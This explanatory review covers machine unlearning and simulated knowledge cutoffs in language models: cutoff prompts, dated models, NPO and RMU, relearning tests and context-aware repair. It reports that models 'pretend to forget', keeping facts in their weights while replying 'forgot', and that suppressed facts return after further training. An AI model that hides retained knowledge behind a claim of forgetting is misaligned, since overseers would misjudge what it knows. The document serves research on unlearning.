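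To reverse these edits, the researchers added an artificial token between the false fact and the question. They adjusted the numbers that represent this token and left the model's weights alone. If e is the false fact, x the question and t the new token, the training minimises

KL( p(y | e, t, x) ‖ p(y | x) ) + KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ p(y | x) )

The first term is the false fact's remaining influence, measured against a clean run. The second term keeps the token from changing the answer when there is no false fact to reverse.

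A single trained token restored the original answer in an average of 82% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 79% for GPT-J, and 58% for GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest of the three. The GPT-2 XL results varied widely between training runs. The token therefore works like a fairly effective disregard instruction, but a user can't type it because it doesn't correspond to any word.

The researchers also looked for tokens with the same effect in the models' existing vocabularies. The best combinations restored 79% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 73% in GPT-J, but less than 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the two older models, successful combinations often included the marker for the beginning of a text, which during training often signals that unrelated text follows. The same marker didn't help Llama.

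Even when the context contained no false fact, the trained tokens changed 9 to 16% of the answers, depending on the model. They are also meant to make the model ignore everything before them, which would be a serious drawback in a conversation with useful earlier messages. The study checked only the first token of each answer, so it doesn't show whether the consequences of the false fact disappeared too. Anyone who can see and edit the full prompt can avoid these problems by deleting the false fact.

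## Can a fact learned in training be removed, or only hidden?

The only sure way to remove a fact from a model is to retrain it without the text that taught the fact. Telling a model to forget something often changes its direct answers, but the fact still influences its other judgements. Adjusting a trained model's weights suppresses facts more thoroughly, but in experiments a little further training has often brought them back. Some of these adjustments also leave the model unable to use the fact when a user supplies it.

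### Telling a model to forget what happened after a date

Researchers who test whether a language model can forecast need questions with known answers, so they often ask about past events. But the model's training data may include the outcomes. One possible solution is to tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this instruction makes a model forecast as if it didn't know the outcomes.

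They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The answers to 201 questions became known before any of the models' training data ended, and the answers to another 276 became known after all of it had ended. The instruction told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than every outcome. If p is the model's probability for an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the forecast's Brier score is

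Brier = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The researchers measured what the instruction failed to suppress as

gap = average Brier (outcomes after training) − average Brier (outcomes before training)

A model that set aside its later knowledge would have a gap near zero. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, including 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress.

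The two groups contain different questions, but human forecasters on Metaculus found them about equally hard. Their average scores were 0.232 and 0.243, a difference far smaller than the models' gaps. In another check, two models answered the same questions about the last quarter of 2024, a period covered by the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although it was slightly worse on questions that neither model could have known about.

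Reasoning models had larger gaps than the others, at 0.086 versus 0.064 when answering directly and 0.097 versus 0.067 when prompted to reason first. Li and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers teaches these models to build arguments toward an outcome they have already learned. A simpler possibility is that the three reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had memorized more outcomes than the other six and so had more to suppress.

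Reading the model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leaks. An automatic audit found no reference to later events in over 98% of the reasoning written under the instruction, yet the gap remained. Some leaks were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was certain that a new country would join NATO in 2023 because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified its membership. But a model can also cite general historical patterns and give a suspiciously accurate probability.

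### Direct questions and their consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, found that an instruction to forget works much better on the fact itself than on what follows from it. They told DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and asked three kinds of question:

| Question | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
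| A later fact | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A word's later meaning | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that the COVID-19 pandemic would delay the games. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that its answer of 2021 depends on it. This is the problem of derived conclusions again, but here the premise is in the weights, with no record of which conclusions depend on it. The score for word meanings is also generous, because any shift towards the old meaning counted as a success.

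Reasoning models did much better on the consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 12 to 20% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Li and colleagues' result. A reasoning model can identify the pandemic as the cause of the delay and work out the answer without it, but a forecast may draw on many scattered memories that the model can't identify and exclude. Gao and colleagues also counted any switch to the other answer as a success, so their test can't detect a smaller influence of the old information on the model's probabilities.

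A better prompt can help. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models write one or two short statements before answering. The first restates the model's cutoff date, and the second recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years. On questions about consequences, writing both raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 59% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 70% for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score to 25%, perhaps because the model wrote down facts from after the cutoff.

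These percentages depend heavily on which questions the test includes. With the same basic instruction and the same measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the consequence questions in Gao and colleagues' study and 57% in this one. This study kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

Asai and colleagues also asked the model whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, given a simulated cutoff up to nine years before the event. The two statements raised Llama's success rate from 72% to 90%. But the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that made the model deny everything would have scored 100%. None of these scores shows that the model would forecast like one that had never learned the outcome.

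### The clean run for a forecast

For facts in the weights, the clean run is a model trained only on text from before the date in question. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve such models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens that a web crawler had collected by the model's cutoff. The examples that taught the models to follow instructions also came from each year's documents, because answers written today by people or models could reveal later events.

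The researchers had the models label about 61,000 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, then compared the labels with the next day's returns. When each headline went to a model whose training data ended before the headline's year, a one-standard-deviation rise in the signal predicted a return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). When the 2024 model labelled all the headlines, the figure was 33.0. Training on data from the period seems to have inflated the result, though the 2024 model also did slightly better on general tests, which could explain part of the difference.

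Yan and colleagues report a larger effect from another calculation. If s_f is the label from the model that couldn't have known the outcome and s_b is the label from the 2024 model, they estimate

return = β₁ · s_f + β₂ · (s_b − s_f) + other terms

and treat a positive β₂ as the advantage of having seen the outcomes, which comes to 26.4 basis points. But β₂ could also be positive if the two models simply made different mistakes, because a second imperfect reading of a headline adds information even when neither reader knows the future. The direct comparison is easier to interpret.

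Models like these are much weaker than frontier models, so their forecasts show how much accuracy remains without leaked knowledge, not how well a frontier model would do. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) therefore call the accuracy of their dated models a conservative lower bound. Dated models can also make up answers about things absent from their training data, as the 2024 DatedGPT model did when asked about Claude Code, which came out in 2025.

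Later text is hard to keep out of training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model that was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 but still writes "Digitized by Google", a phrase left over from scanning the books.

Researchers who can't train a model only on text from before a given date can test indirectly whether later knowledge leaks into its forecasts. One test in *Fake Date Tests* (2026) asks a model for the same economic forecast twice, with the same information cutoff and the same description of the economy. Only the stated date changes, from one in the past to one after the model's release. A model that used only the permitted information would give the same distribution of forecasts both times. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model to recall each outcome from just a name and a date, then checks whether its forecasts are most accurate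 where its recall is strongest. That pattern should disappear for outcomes that came after the training data ended.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the data to be removed. This guarantees that the data has no influence, but retraining a large model for every removal request would be far too expensive. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model to try to make it behave as the retrained model would.

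Most approximate methods use two sets of examples, a forget set S_f and a retain set S_r of things the model should still know. According to Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, most of them adjust the weights w to minimise some version of

L(w) = −λ_f · L_f(S_f, w) + λ_r · L_r(S_r, w)

L_f and L_r measure the model's error on the two sets, and the λs weight them. Ordinary training reduces error, but the minus sign makes this procedure increase error on the forget set, which is why the simplest version is called gradient ascent.

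Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. If the error on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer, the error keeps growing as p approaches zero, and the model can lose unrelated abilities along the way. A probability near zero is also the wrong target. Suppose a model retrained without the fact would still guess an author's birthplace correctly with probability 0.10. Pushing the probability down to 0.0001 would make the unlearned model less like the retrained one, and the unusually low value could reveal what someone had tried to remove. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

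Later methods are more controlled. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the answers to be forgotten less likely than they are under a reference copy of the model. Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's hidden states on the forget set while limiting changes on the retain set.

Researchers usually test these methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They teach a model about all the authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. No model had learned about these authors beforehand, so researchers can produce the clean run with little compute by teaching the original model about only the remaining authors.

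### Unlearning by prompt and by training

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU to compare four methods that train the weights with two that change only the prompt. One of the two, in-context unlearning, puts worked examples before the question, with correct answers about authors the model should remember and a wrong answer to the question it should forget. The other, SPUL, adds trained vectors to the prompt instead of words.

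The table gives the forget quality of Llama-3.2-3B after each method. A score near 1 means a statistical test couldn't distinguish Llama's answers about the forgotten authors from those of a model that never learned about them.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO (training) | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
| SimNPO (training) | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 |
| AltPO (training) | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
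| RMU (training) | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 |
| In-context unlearning (prompt) | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| SPUL (prompt) | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the prompt methods collapse as the number of forgotten authors grows. The table may exaggerate this, because forget quality in TOFU is the p-value of a test for a difference between two models. Such a test detects smaller differences when it has more data, and here the number of questions rose from 40 to 400. On a separate measure, which compares the model's probabilities for right and wrong answers, SPUL scored about the same for 2, 10 and 20 authors (0.717, 0.708 and 0.723). But the training methods mostly kept high forget-quality scores on the same larger tests, so they did come closer to the clean run.

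Facts could remain in a model despite high forget quality. When the researchers questioned the four trained models less directly about the two authors, they counted 73 to 84% of the answers as revealing targeted information, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. These rates are uncertain, because a person who checked ten of the automatic judgements agreed with only seven. The comparison also doesn't include a model that never learned about the two authors, though such a model would sometimes guess right.

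### Testing whether a fact is really gone

When a model stops stating a fact, the fact may be gone from its weights, or the weights may still hold it in a form the model doesn't use. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes true forgetting from partial weakening of the knowledge inside the model and from behavioural suppression, in which the model only stops giving the answer. It classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

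Relearning tests help to tell suppression from removal. Researchers train the unlearned model briefly on related material that doesn't contain the forgotten facts, then check whether those facts come back. Let R(k) be the share of forgotten facts that a model gives correctly after k steps of this training. The predictions are

removal: R_unlearned(k) ≈ R_retrained(k)

suppression: R_unlearned(k) > R_retrained(k)

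As an invented example, suppose an unlearned model and a retrained one both answer 2% of the questions correctly at first. After the extra training, the retrained model answers 3% correctly and the unlearned one 60%. The new text didn't contain the answers, so the unlearned model's weights must still have held them.

Comparison with a retrained model matters most when the extra training includes the forgotten facts, because any model can learn those again. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that teaching restored much of a model's lost accuracy but not all of it, and that the shortfall was larger when more had been unlearned. It had no retrained model for comparison, so the recovery could reflect either old knowledge or new learning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did include one. Models unlearned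 by gradient ascent, by NPO or by training to answer "I don't know" recovered the facts quickly. The paper's new method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied why harmless further training brings forgotten facts back. They found that text related to the forgotten topic lost most of its advantage in restoring facts when models trained on every set of text for the same number of steps. Earlier work had concluded that the effect depends on how closely the new text matches the forgotten topic, but its sets of text differed in size, so the models trained on them for different numbers of steps.

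They then trained a Llama 2 model to forget 10 of TOFU's invented authors. With all three unlearning methods they tried, further training on text about other authors, written with sentence structure similar to the forgotten material, restored more of the forgotten names than further training on text about the forgotten authors. SCRUB, the method that suppressed the names soonest, was especially vulnerable to relearning. An invented author's exact full name is hard to guess, so these recoveries are good evidence that the names were still in the weights.

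One explanation is that unlearning had mostly taught the model not to answer questions in a certain form, and further training on that form reversed this. Yoon and colleagues therefore propose rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning. They report that this makes relearning much less effective, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to other knowledge.

Companies routinely train a finished model further for a new purpose, and this could unintentionally restore a fact that an earlier team believed it had removed. A developer who needs the removal to last would have to test the model again after each round of training.

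It is less clear how well these findings apply to facts that appeared many times in a model's original training. TOFU's facts are about invented people and come from one short round of training, and the models in these studies are small. A widely reported fact is probably harder to remove, because much of the model's other training text supports it.

### Models trained to say "forgot"

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) trained models to withhold a fact on request instead of losing it permanently. The user puts special markers around a word in the prompt, and the model should reply "forgot" if the question depends on that word. For example, if the marked word is "Paris" and the question is "Where would you find the Eiffel Tower?", the model should reply "forgot", but if the marked word is "Japan", it should answer normally.

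After training, on questions about authors like those in its training examples, Llama 2 7B correctly replied "forgot" to 85% of the questions it should not have answered and correctly answered 80% of the others. On general knowledge, it correctly withheld 92% of the answers it should have, but correctly answered only 43% of the other questions. Mistral 7B withheld only 46% of the general knowledge answers it should have, and correctly answered 74% of the other questions.

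An ordinary instruction scored zero on both measures, probably more because of the scoring than the models' abilities. A model counted as forgetting only if it produced the word "forgot", and it is hard to believe that an untrained Llama 2 couldn't answer a single ordinary question. With five examples in the prompt, it replied "forgot" in 90% of the cases where it should have, but answered only 25% of the other questions.

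Takashiro and colleagues then examined the models with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see which word ranks highest at each layer. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared in the middle layers whether or not it was the marked word, and "Forgot" ranked highest only in the last layer. The researchers conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

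The conclusion is sound if it means only that the fact was still in the weights. The training rewarded the model for printing a word under certain conditions and did not reward it for erasing anything. The researchers also scored how consistently the answer appeared across layers. The scores were low (0.02 to 0.42), and almost always zero when they trained only the last layer. They interpret the zeros as more aggressive forgetting, but training only the last layer leaves the hidden states of all earlier layers unchanged, so the zeros show that this measure can miss knowledge that is still there.

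A reply of "forgot" also differs from the clean run, since a model that had never learned where the Eiffel Tower is would guess or reply "I don't know." The method is better suited to controlling who receives an answer, for example when a company's assistant serves both employees and outside consultants.

### When the model can no longer use the fact

Suppose a company removes a person's records from a model's weights for privacy, and that person later pastes the records into a conversation and asks for help with a form. A model retrained without the records could read them like any other text, but Peng and colleagues found that models that had undergone unlearning often couldn't.

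One study tested six unlearning methods on two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, using facts about the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. In one example, the context stated that an author grew up in Karachi. After unlearning with NPO, Gemma answered that she grew up in Tokyo, and after RMU it produced meaningless text. All six methods reduced Gemma's use of facts supplied in the context, by 15.5% to 100%. The penalty on the forgotten answers apparently applied even when the answer was in the prompt. This failure is also evidence that an unlearned model isn't equivalent to one retrained without the forgotten data.

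The proposed repair, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the objective:

λ_c · KL( p_w(· | q, c) ‖ p_orig(· | q, c) )

Here q is a question about a forgotten fact, c is a context that states the fact, p_w is the model during unlearning and p_orig is the original model. This term penalises p_w for answering differently from p_orig when given the context, while the first term still discourages p_w from recalling the fact without it.

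The table gives an automatic judge's scores, from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better for questions without the fact, and higher scores are better for questions with it.

| Model and method | Without the fact: standard | Without the fact: repaired | With the fact: standard | With the fact: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
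| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The repair almost completely restored the models' use of supplied facts. It had little downside, although both models recalled slightly more unaided after NPO. Models trained with UNDIAL, which trains towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones, needed less repair but also forgot less. The repair still helped when the context was long or contained conflicting statements, but by a smaller amount.

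Peng and colleagues judged forgetting by direct questions, which can't distinguish removal from suppression. A relearning test would show whether the repaired models retain more of the forgotten facts than the standard ones. The repair is meant for harmless material, such as a user's own records or a copyrighted book. A developer who removes dangerous knowledge may prefer a model that can't use it even when someone supplies it.
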